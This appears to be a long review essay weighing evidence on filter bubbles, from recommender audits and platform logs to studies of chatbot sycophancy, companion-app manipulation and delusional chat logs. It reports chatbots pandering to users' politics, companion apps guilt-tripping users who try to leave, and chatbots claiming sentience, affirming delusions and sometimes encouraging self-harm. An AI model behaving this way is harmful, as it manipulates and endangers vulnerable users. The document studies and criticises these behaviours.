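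An older kind of simulation represents each user's opinion as a single number. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, gave 500 simulated users opinions between −1 and 1. Each user ignores any post more than 0.45 away from their own opinion and moves part of the way towards the average of the rest. For example, a user at 0.2 who sees posts at 0.4, 0.6 and −0.5 ignores the last one. The other two average 0.5, so a user who moves half the distance ends up at 0.35. Users also sometimes unfollow an account they disagree with and instead follow one whose recommended post they agree with.

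Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of recommending posts. When the software picked the posts closest to a user's current opinion, the network split into like-minded clusters before opinions moved apart. When it picked people who shared many contacts with the user, opinions usually moved apart before the network split. Clustering is expected in this model because users never listen to opponents and can replace them with allies, so the order of events is more informative. If real networks develop as they do under the first kind of recommendation, a survey could show no rise in polarisation even though the conditions for it were already in place.

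### An audit of Google

An audit removes one source of doubt because it tests a real platform. It still needs a way to separate personalisation from ordinary variation, which Pariser's screenshots lacked. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues ran every search in triplicate for *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), which extended an audit they first published in 2013.

Researchers paid 200 people with Google accounts to let a script make 80 searches from their browsers. Each time, two newly created accounts made the same search at the same moment. The new accounts had almost no history, so Google had no reason to treat them differently from each other. Any difference between their results was noise, such as an update to Google's index or a trial of a new ranking on some users. If, for example, 5 results in 100 differed between the two new accounts, and 17 in 100 differed between the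 real user and a new account, the researchers would attribute the extra 12 to personalisation.

To keep this comparison fair, the researchers waited 11 minutes between searches, because Google's results depended partly on what the user had searched for in the previous ten minutes. Somebody who typed "test" and then "touring", for example, got pages about the Turing test. The researchers also sent all the searches to the same Google address, because data centres in different places returned different results.

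On average, personalisation changed 11.7 per cent of Google's results, or a little more than one on a page of ten. It changed 15.8 per cent of Bing's results in a test with 100 people. The top results changed least on both search engines. Factual questions such as "what is gout" produced almost no personalisation, while shop names and a few political searches, including "greece" and "human rights", produced a lot.

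To find out what caused the differences, Hannák and colleagues created accounts that were identical except for one trait, such as the owner's age, sex, browser or past searches. Each account made 120 searches a day for 30 days. Only login status and the location of the user's computer had an effect larger than the noise. The most personalised results of real Google users also differed mostly by location, for example by listing different branches of the same shop.

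This confirms that Google personalised its results but contradicts the idea that it sorted people by their opinions. The finding has limits, since the data date from 2012 and 2013, and a month of scripted searches produces far less data than Google holds on a real person after years of use. Google also switched off some personalisation for the type of connection that the paid volunteers had to use, so 11.7 per cent is a minimum. Still, this was the most direct test of Pariser's founding example, and it found much less than he had feared.

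### Two audits of YouTube

YouTube has more room to personalise than a search engine, and audits of it have produced seemingly contradictory results. *YouTube’s Filter Bubble Problem is Worse for Fox News Viewers*, published in October 2021 by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reports strong filter bubbles. The group's researchers opened new accounts and watched popular videos from either Fox News, a conservative channel, or MSNBC, a liberal one. They then watched the next 100 recommended videos. For the Fox account, 90 of the 100 came from Fox. For the MSNBC account, 14 of the first 20 came from MSNBC, but 46 of the remaining 80 came from Fox. The researchers did not find that the recommendations became more radical over time.

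Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, reached a very different conclusion, and the journal *PNAS* published their study in 2024. They had the browsing records of a large panel of Americans, and from these they took sequences of 120 videos that real people had watched. For each sequence they ran four scripted accounts, or bots, in two stages:

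1. All four bots watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each of them.
2. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three ignored the person and followed only recommendations: the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues then compared how partisan the videos were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real person's last 60 videos average 0.20 on a scale where 0 is the political centre and higher numbers are further right. If the bot that clicked on the top recommendation averages 0.12, the recommendations were more moderate than the person's own choices. They found that the bots' videos were more moderate under all three rules. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for those who watched the most far-right videos.

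In a second experiment, bots with a history of watching far-right videos switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

The two audits can both be right, because they make different comparisons. The Tech Transparency Project compared a Fox account with an MSNBC account and found that YouTube responds to what people watch. It did not compare either account with a real viewer. If a viewer with the same history would have chosen 95 Fox videos out of 100, then recommending 90 is a slight push towards variety, but if they would have chosen 50, YouTube was narrowing what they saw. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did make the comparison with real viewers, so their audit is much better evidence of whether YouTube was responsible.

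Other differences may have contributed. The Tech Transparency Project's accounts had watched only one channel's news, whereas real histories include music and cookery. The project also counted videos by channel, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored how partisan each channel was. Neither audit can show what YouTube did before 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline material, so they don't refute the early stories about far-right recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also used only desktop viewing and compressed months of it into two or three days.

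Their benchmark also has a subtler weakness, because the real person chose those last 60 videos on YouTube, with recommendations on the screen, possibly after years of using the site. If YouTube had helped to create a taste for far-right videos, the comparison would count that taste as the person's own. The audit can therefore measure what happens when somebody with a given history lets the algorithm choose what to watch, but not how much the algorithm contributed to that history.

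Most audits have no such benchmark, and many don't even imitate a user. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, found that most studies started from chosen videos and followed random chains of recommendations, without accounting for personal history. Audits without a benchmark can also disagree about the direction of a bias. The Tech Transparency Project reported that YouTube favoured Fox, while *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, based on an audit with 360 bots, reported a bias to the left.

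A recent audit of TikTok is larger and more careful but has the same gap. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 bots over 27 weeks and recorded more than 280,000 recommendations. Bots that had watched Republican videos received about 11.5 per cent more material from their own side than Democratic bots did. Democratic bots received about 7.5 per cent more from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats. Likes, views and follower counts did not explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot tell whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else caused it. The skew raises concern about fairness, but it isn't quite a filter bubble, since Democratic bots saw more opposing material.

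### Audits of flattery

Sycophancy is the obvious thing to audit in chatbots. In an early attempt, *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) rewrote 333 tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism as statements of opinion and sent them to five chatbots. On average the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.63 to 6.22. All five chatbots are now obsolete, and some were very small even by 2024 standards.

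The method also could not show whether a chatbot was flattering its user, and newer models would not fix this. A chatbot that agrees that climate change is a serious threat may be flattering the user, or it may have been trained on text that treats this as true. To tell the difference, researchers need to send the same question from users with opposing views and see whether the answer changes.

*AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok by having language models play users with various political outlooks, who revealed their leanings only indirectly. These simulated users talked with the chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, depending on the user's politics. The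 effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views.

This comes closer to Pariser's original fear than anything in the Google audit. Two people can ask about the same fact and get different answers because the software has inferred their politics. But the 60 to 90 per cent range measures how often the chatbots changed their answers, so a chatbot that softened one sentence would count the same as one that abandoned the facts. Simulated users may also press their views more persistently than people do, which would give a chatbot more to adapt to.

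### Audits of variety

To test the UN panel's worry about growing uniformity, researchers have to measure how varied the answers are. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 language models with a Google search on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop.

They put 200 differently worded requests about each topic to each model, split the answers into about 70 million individual claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species:

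D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim accounts for 70 per cent of its output and the other three for 10 per cent each, D is only about 2.6, because the model mostly repeats itself. A model with twice the D of another is in effect twice as varied.

Every model was less varied than the top 40 Google results. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, against 3,110 for the search, so the search was 18.7 per cent more varied. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release from September, mistakenly describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google, when 2,621 is about 16 per cent less than 3,110.

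The press release also warns of "knowledge collapse", a lasting loss in the range of what people know. Wright and colleagues share the worry, but some of their results weigh against it. Variety rose over the past three years in every family of models except one. It was also higher when a model had access to web pages, as many chatbots now do. But larger models were less varied than smaller ones, and web pages increased variety more for American topics than for those of many other countries.

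The comparison with search describes the variety available to a large population, not what any one person sees. Few people read 40 web pages on a topic or ask a chatbot the same question in 200 ways. More variety also isn't always better, because the measure counts true and false claims equally. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism, for example, is better served by a narrow answer.

Because chatbots consult the web, an outsider can also influence what several of them tell voters, at little cost and within weeks. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes tests by *The Washington Post* in the last weeks before the midterms. ChatGPT cited an obscure website called the Ballot Brief in 22 per cent of its answers to election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot did so in 75 per cent. One man had used AI to build the site, aiming to influence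 chatbots. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on established voter guides, but by the second round of tests it was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief too. The tests don't show whether any voter changed their mind.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and usually earn more when people stay longer. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas describes an audit of how five major apps responded when users tried to leave. All five used what he calls emotional manipulation. Some replies made the user feel guilty, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In others the character acted as if the user needed permission to go, and in one it described grabbing the user's wrist.

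De Freitas thinks such replies work by making the chatbot seem distressed. Users then stay both because they want comfort and because they feel responsible for a character that appears to need them. This is a plausible route to dependence with no real counterpart in a ranked feed.

This is good evidence for the first link of the dependence claim, because researchers can read the replies instead of guessing what the apps are capable of. But a finding that all five apps use such tactics doesn't show whether they do so in most goodbyes or in a few. Some users may also have asked for a clingy character. To show that the app caused a longer conversation, researchers would have to compare that conversation with one in which the same user got a plain goodbye.

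### Do chatbots moderate opinion?

The most optimistic simulation of chatbots appeared in the *Financial Times* on 28 March 2026. It drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the newspaper's data journalist John Burn-Murdoch reports that all the chatbots he tested nudged people away from extreme positions. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines.

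Many readers took this as evidence that AI might repair some of the damage they attribute to social media. Kotran, for example, says the simulation inspired his argument that chatbots could counterbalance polarising feeds. He reasons that businesses pay for accurate answers, and that ordinary users benefit too.

Burn-Murdoch used language models to simulate the users whose opinions the chatbots nudged. A critique in UnHerd (2026) by James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, explains the method. The simulated users discussed political questions with each chatbot, and Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of their starting opinion (80 per cent) and the chatbot's answer (20 per cent). Rosen-Birch objects that the 20 per cent figure came from a study of chatbots that researchers had instructed to persuade people, and that nothing justifies applying it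 to every conversation.

The objection is even stronger than he makes it, because the formula nearly guarantees the result. If two users are at −8 and +8 on a scale from −10 to +10, and a chatbot answers +1 to both, their new opinions are −6.2 and +6.6. The distance between them falls by a fifth, from 16 to 12.8, and it would fall by a fifth for any answer the chatbot gave to both. The formula makes a user more extreme only if the chatbot's answer is more extreme than the user's opinion. If the chatbot instead panders, answering −6 to the first user and +6 to the second, their new opinions are −7.6 and +7.6, which is still moderation under the formula, although the chatbot told each of them most of what they wanted to hear.

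A chatbot can move a long way towards a user with extreme views and still be less extreme than that user. Burn-Murdoch's finding that sycophantic chatbots still have a moderating effect is therefore consistent with what *AI Pandering* reports, which is that chatbots give different users different accounts of reality. Burn-Murdoch's article says that he allowed for sycophancy, so Rosen-Birch is wrong to suggest that he ignored it. But when a chatbot mostly agrees with them, real people may become more certain rather than drift towards its position, and averaging the user's opinion with the chatbot's cannot represent that.

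Burn-Murdoch's evidence about what the chatbots said is more useful than his estimate of how far they would move people. It suggests that the leading chatbots of early 2026 did not push hardliners toward more extreme views, unlike a feed that rewards outrage. That difference may not last. Brady and Finkel point out in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that a free product paid for by advertisers makes money by capturing attention. A company that came to depend on advertising could train its next model differently, and an audit of the current model would not reveal this in advance.

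None of these chatbot audits has a benchmark like the one that Hosseinmardi and colleagues used for YouTube, and it would be harder to build. Researchers could replay the user's messages from a real conversation up to a certain point, then compare the answer the user got with one from a less flattering model. But the comparison would hold for only one reply, because the user's next message responded to the original answer, and nobody knows what they would have written after a different one. A script would have to invent the rest of the user's side of the conversation. Until researchers solve that problem, audits can establish the first link, that a chatbot tends to flatter, repeat itself or cling, but they can't establish that the chatbot, rather than the user, is responsible for where a long conversation ends up.

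## Records of what real users saw and did

A log of real behaviour avoids that problem, because it records what the person typed or clicked next. Some researchers ask volunteers to install software that records their browsing, while others use data a platform already stores. The most useful logs separate what was available to a person, what the system showed them and what they clicked on. If the share of opposing views falls between the first and second stages, the ranking removed them, whereas a fall between the second and third means the reader chose not to click on them.

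### What readers visited

An early large study could see only the last stage. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, used records from a Microsoft browser toolbar for March to May 2013. They started with 1.2 million American users and kept the 50,383, about 4 per cent, who had read at least ten substantial news articles and two opinion pieces. They scored each outlet by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican at the last presidential election. The *New York Times* scored 0.31 and Fox News 0.59. A reader's own score, μ, was the typical score of the outlets they read, and segregation was the typical distance between two readers picked at random:

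segregation = √E[(μᵢ − μⱼ)²] = √2 × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of readers' scores. For news reports that people reached by going straight to an outlet, σ was 0.076, which gives a segregation of 0.11. That is the distance between ABC News and Fox News.

| How readers reached the article | News reports | Opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Directly, from the outlet's own site | 0.11 | 0.13 |
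| Social media and web email | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Readers were furthest apart when they used search engines and social media, as Pariser would have predicted, but they also came across more articles from the opposing side there than when they went straight to an outlet. To see how both can happen, suppose two people each visit one favourite site, scoring 0.45 and 0.50. They are only 0.05 apart, and neither sees any variety. Through a search engine, one reads outlets scoring 0.30, 0.35 and 0.55, and the other reads outlets scoring 0.45, 0.60 and 0.60. Their averages are now 0.15 apart, but each has read an outlet on the other side of the middle.

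The effects were also small in practice. Opinion pieces made up only 6 per cent of this reading, people reached 79 per cent of news reports directly, and only about 1 in 300 clicks on Facebook links led to substantial news.

In Flaxman and colleagues' study, most people's news was moderate, but few people were comparing the two sides. Two-thirds of readers had scores between 0.41 and 0.54, near the centre. But 78 per cent got most of their news from a single outlet, and readers away from the centre took less than 5 per cent of their partisan articles from the opposing side. Researchers often summarise such results by saying that most people have a mixed news diet, a description that needs some care.

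The toolbar did not record which search results or posts appeared on screen, so Flaxman and colleagues could not say why search divided readers most. Google might have tailored the results. Readers might also have typed different words, such as "obamacare" instead of "health care reform", or picked different links from the same page.

### What Facebook and Google showed

Facebook's own researchers could see what friends shared, what the feed displayed and what users clicked. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) followed 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles, from July 2014 to January 2015. They examined 226,000 links to serious news and opinion, and called a story cross-cutting if mainly the other side shared it. Counting links of every leaning, there were 3.8 billion cases in which a friend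 had shared one with a user, 903 million in which the feed displayed it, and 59 million in which the user clicked on it.

Friends did the most to limit variety, especially for liberals. If people had received stories from random users, about 45 per cent of the stories liberals got and 40 per cent of those conservatives got would have been cross-cutting. Among the stories their friends shared, the figures were 24 per cent for liberals and 35 per cent for conservatives.

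Ranking then made a cross-cutting story 8 per cent less likely to appear than an agreeable one for liberals, and 5 per cent less likely for conservatives. For example, if a liberal's feed showed 25 of every 100 agreeable stories, it would show 23 of every 100 cross-cutting ones. When a cross-cutting story did appear, liberals were 6 per cent less likely to click on it than on an agreeable one, and conservatives 17 per cent less likely. The click figures allow for a story's place in the feed, because ranking decides the order and people click less on links further down.

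Facebook (2015) reported that, for both groups together, cross-cutting stories made up 29.5 per cent of the serious news that friends shared, 28.9 per cent of what appeared in people's feeds and 24.9 per cent of what they clicked on. The summary that *Science* printed with the article gives 15 per cent for the effect of ranking and 70 per cent for clicks, but these figures don't match the article's results.

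Bakshy and colleagues conclude that users' choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than Facebook's algorithm did. Their numbers support this for conservatives, but for liberals the algorithm had a slightly larger effect than clicking. All three worked for Facebook at the time, though they say the company put no limits on what they could publish beyond its data and ethics rules.

The sample was also unusual. *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), a follow-up post by the same researchers, reports that only a quarter of active American adults on Facebook gave an identifiable political position. Those who did were more often men and used the site more. Within the sample, people with weaker political leanings saw and clicked on more cross-cutting stories, so the average user probably saw more varied news than these figures suggest.

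Researchers without access to Google's data had to capture the results pages themselves. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the results on their screens during the 2018 and 2020 elections. *Nature* published the study in 2023, with 275 participants for the 2018 election and 418 for the 2020 election, according to Northeastern Global News. The researchers scored news sites from −1, if only Democrats shared them on Twitter, to +1, if only Republicans did. They then compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat.

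| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the Google results they saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News in the results they clicked on | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News in all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the news that Google showed to people with opposing politics differed by about as much as *The Washington Post* differs from *The New York Times*. The gap in what they chose to click on was more than twice as large. Age, other personal traits and search terms largely explained the gap in what they saw. Hannák and colleagues had found that past searches barely affected Google's results when scripted accounts made identical queries. Robertson and colleagues show that people with opposing politics also saw similar news when they typed their own queries, which is a stronger test of Pariser's 2011 claim.

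### Who watches the extreme material

Even if the average effect is small, a few people could still have very extreme feeds. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues looked for such people in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023). They recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020, including the recommendations that YouTube displayed. Most had no contact with alternative or extremist channels. Only 6 per cent watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15 per cent watched one from an "alternative" channel, a milder category that overlaps with what others call "anti-woke".

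Viewing was very uneven within those minorities. Only 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist videos. That is about seven people in this sample, so any description of them is rough. Viewing of mainstream news channels was also concentrated, with 3.8 per cent of participants accounting for 80 per cent of the views.

Chen and colleagues also turned the idea of a rabbit hole into something they could count, by adding conditions one at a time:

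| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was more extreme than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Whether rabbit holes were rare depends on whether one counts visits or viewers. They accounted for one visit in 10,000 but affected 3 per cent of viewers, which in an audience of 100 million would be 3 million people in less than half a year. For most of those people, the rabbit hole may have been a single video. People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93 per cent of the views of such channels, and about half of all visits to alternative and extremist videos came from links outside YouTube.

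People's attitudes also predicted their viewing. Most participants had answered questions about women and race in a 2018 survey, and those who had expressed the most hostility towards women watched far more of both kinds of channel in 2020. The videos they watched in 2020 can't have caused the answers they gave in 2018. This fits the idea that viewers look for such material better than the idea that they come across it by chance.

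### Single stories and whole outlets

The log study that seems to support the filter bubble claim most covers far more people. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) analysed grouped data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election. They found that liberals and conservatives formed strongly separate audiences for political news. The separation was greater for the news displayed to users than for the news available to them, and greater still for the news they engaged with. A substantial part of the news supply had an almost entirely conservative audience, and misinformation was common in that part.

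They used an index that runs from 0, when both sides read the same things, to 1, when they share nothing. To calculate it, they took the conservative share of each item's audience, averaged it across everything conservatives read, and subtracted the average across everything liberals read. The result depends heavily on what counts as an item. For example, a newspaper might run two stories, one read by ninety conservatives and ten liberals, the other by ten conservatives and ninety liberals. If the whole newspaper is one item, its audience is evenly split and the index is 0. If each story is an item, the conservatives' average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, the liberals' average is 0.18, and the index is 0.64.

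Real newspapers are somewhat like this. Crooked Timber's *Unbundling and Abundance* describes research in which the *Wall Street Journal* looked centrist as a whole, although only a tiny percentage of its stories had a centrist audience. Flaxman and colleagues scored whole outlets, as did Robertson and colleagues, so both studies probably understate how much the two sides' reading differs. If Google had shown conservatives a newspaper's conservative columns and liberals its liberal ones, the browser-extension study would have recorded no difference.

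Whether Facebook's ranking appears to increase segregation also depends on whether links are counted by outlet or by story. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, points out that González-Bailón and colleagues found segregation rose after ranking only when they counted by outlet. When they counted by story, segregation was higher at every stage, but ranking added nothing on average. It slightly increased segregation for links posted by users and pages, and reduced it for links posted in groups. Messing is not neutral, because he worked at Facebook and co-wrote the 2015 study. But his argument doesn't depend on trusting him, because González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warn that counting by outlet understates segregation.

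These results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Political news is a small part of what most people read online, and most of the outlets they use are moderate. Within the political news that circulates on Facebook, people on the left and right often read different stories, and a small group consumes most of the extreme material. The logs provide good evidence of echo chambers among people who follow politics, but much weaker evidence that ranking algorithms created them.

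### When earlier recommendations shape later choices

Logs have the same weakness as Hosseinmardi and colleagues' benchmark, because earlier recommendations may have shaped what looks like the user's own choice. If Facebook suggests a political group and the user joins, the group's posts from then on count as available material, and researchers using the log would not attribute their presence to either the ranking or the suggestion. Messing raises this problem himself, naming the systems that recommend friends, pages and groups. The problem matters a great deal here because Lazer says in Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says* that pages and groups, more than exchanges between users, account for much of the segregation.

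The count of rabbit holes on YouTube has the same problem. Someone who subscribed to an extremist channel in 2018 because YouTube kept recommending it would be excluded in 2020 as a subscriber making a free choice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that YouTube might have strengthened some viewers' hostility before the 2018 survey measured it, and they describe their count as a lower limit.

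The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that algorithms are the real cause. Newspaper readers who typed in an outlet's address also kept mostly to one outlet, and they couldn't have picked up that habit from a feed. A longer log would help only if it began before the person joined the platform. Changing the ranking for randomly chosen users, as researchers did on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, would separate the algorithm's influence from that of users' own choices, but even that would miss habits people had already formed.

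### What companies count in chatbot conversations

A chatbot's log records both sides of the conversation in order. Nobody can divide it into what was available, shown and clicked, because a chatbot has no pool of unseen answers. Companies hold nearly all of these logs and use other language models to label the conversations, since no team could read millions of private ones.

In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used such software on more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. The first finding resembles the YouTube results and needs the same qualification, since a few people account for most of almost any online activity. The second does not show whether the heavy use or the dependence came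 first. The project included a randomised trial to investigate that.

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of distress in a given week. It put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07 per cent, explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at 0.15 per cent, and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at another 0.15 per cent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, a figure that Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, also cite. The arithmetic gives a startling number:

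0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

This is a good reason for OpenAI to care how ChatGPT answers people in crisis, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the crisis. For that we would need to know what share of similar people who don't use ChatGPT show the same signs in a week, which the log doesn't record. If that share were 0.10 per cent, 800,000 of the 1.2 million would have been in crisis anyway, and ChatGPT might be responsible for the other 400,000. If it were 0.15 per cent, there would be no excess to explain. If it were 0.20 per cent, 400,000 fewer ChatGPT users would be in crisis than expected.

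OpenAI can't calculate the rate among non-users from its own records, because non-users leave no conversations to label. Researchers would have to ask users and non-users the same questions, and would still need to allow for differences in age, loneliness and earlier illness. Non-users can't be emotionally attached to ChatGPT, so comparing the two groups on attachment makes little sense. It would be more useful to study whether attached users see less of other people than they otherwise would.

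The software's mistakes also matter more when the problem is rare. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is in crisis, and that the software detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to count a subtler harm by classifying 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs or lead them to let the chatbot make their moral judgements or personal decisions. In a severe case involving false beliefs, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is plotting against them.

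Severe cases of that kind occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software, which made up some 40 per cent of use. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the rate among people who use a chatbot mainly to discuss their personal lives.

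Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would be severe cases of potential reality distortion. This count doesn't show how many people are affected. The 760 cases in every million conversations could come from 760 people with one each, or from 38 people with twenty each. The first would suggest an occasional lapse that could affect anyone, and the second a serious problem for a few people.

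The researchers also searched for signs that the potential had become real, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They think the true rates are higher, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so. Regret is likely to be undercounted in this way, but some users who acted on a conspiracy theory probably believed it before they opened Claude, so not all of these cases count as harm caused by Claude.

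Another Claude model did the grading, and Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a grader could call every moderate case severe and still meet it. The rates are better for comparing subjects than as exact counts.

When Claude distorted reality, it did so mostly by agreeing with what users already believed, and less often by inventing something false. Users typically sought this agreement and built on it. In most of the patterns the researchers identified, the beliefs grew more elaborate as the conversation went on. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others, so training on such ratings could reinforce the behaviour.

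In conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the mix of people who left ratings may have changed too, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

### Transcripts of delusional conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, published in March 2026, Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who came to harm. They obtained some of the logs through a support group and others through journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs, drew up 28 kinds of message to look for, and had a language model label the rest.

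The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21 per cent of their messages, and in more than a third they told the user that the user's ideas had grand significance. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

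Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 per cent. They also say that chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases where users expressed violent thoughts, but elsewhere give the figure as 17 per cent. The lower figure may be a slip, since it matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. Their figure for sycophancy also varies, from more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages in one passage to more than 70 per cent in another.

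Two of the researchers checked every message that the software had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They agreed with 85 per cent of the flags for suicidal thoughts but only 62 per cent of those for violent thoughts. The logs came from people in serious trouble, among whom real cases should be unusually common, so the software would probably raise a larger share of false alarms in ordinary conversations.

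These transcripts are much better evidence of what happens in a delusional conversation than press reports are, because they record both the user's words and the chatbot's. But Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, and they had no ordinary users for comparison. If 70 or 80 per cent of chatbot replies to most contented users are also flattering, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded. Flattery might still be dangerous for someone already at risk, as cognitive accounts of psychosis would suggest. To find out, researchers would have to label the logs of similar users who stayed well.

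The same gap prevents a comparison of models. Of the chats in the study, 81 per cent were with GPT-4o and 12 per cent with GPT-5. Many of the participants would have used GPT-4o even if the two models were equally safe, because it had been ChatGPT's standard model for more than a year. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people had long conversations with each model, and OpenAI holds those records.

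## Surveys and population trends

Platform logs cover only a platform's own users. Surveys can also reach people who never open a feed or a chatbot, and some surveys have used the same questions for decades. Researchers can therefore use them to check whether a harm grew fastest among the people most exposed to its supposed cause.

### Polarisation among people who were rarely online

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, ran this check on the American National Election Studies, a long series of face-to-face surveys. Their index combined nine measures of polarisation, including affective polarisation and the share of voters who chose the same party for president and the House of Representatives. They compared age groups because age strongly predicts internet use.

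| | Aged 18–39 | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Used social media in 2012 | 80% | Under 20% |
| Saw information about the 2012 campaign online | 60% | 26% |
| Rise in the polarisation index, 1996–2012 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Polarisation scores rose more than seven times as much among the oldest people as among the young. If social media had raised every user's score by the same amount, and nothing else had changed, the rise among the oldest would have been at most a quarter of the rise among the young. Boxell and colleagues later extended the data to 2016 and reported, in a summary for the Cato Institute, that polarisation rose twice as much among people aged 65 and over as among those under 40.

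They compared age groups instead of internet users and non-users for a good reason. Most people were offline in 1996 and online by 2012, so the average internet user's opinions could change simply because different people had joined. The same researchers give this warning in *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*.

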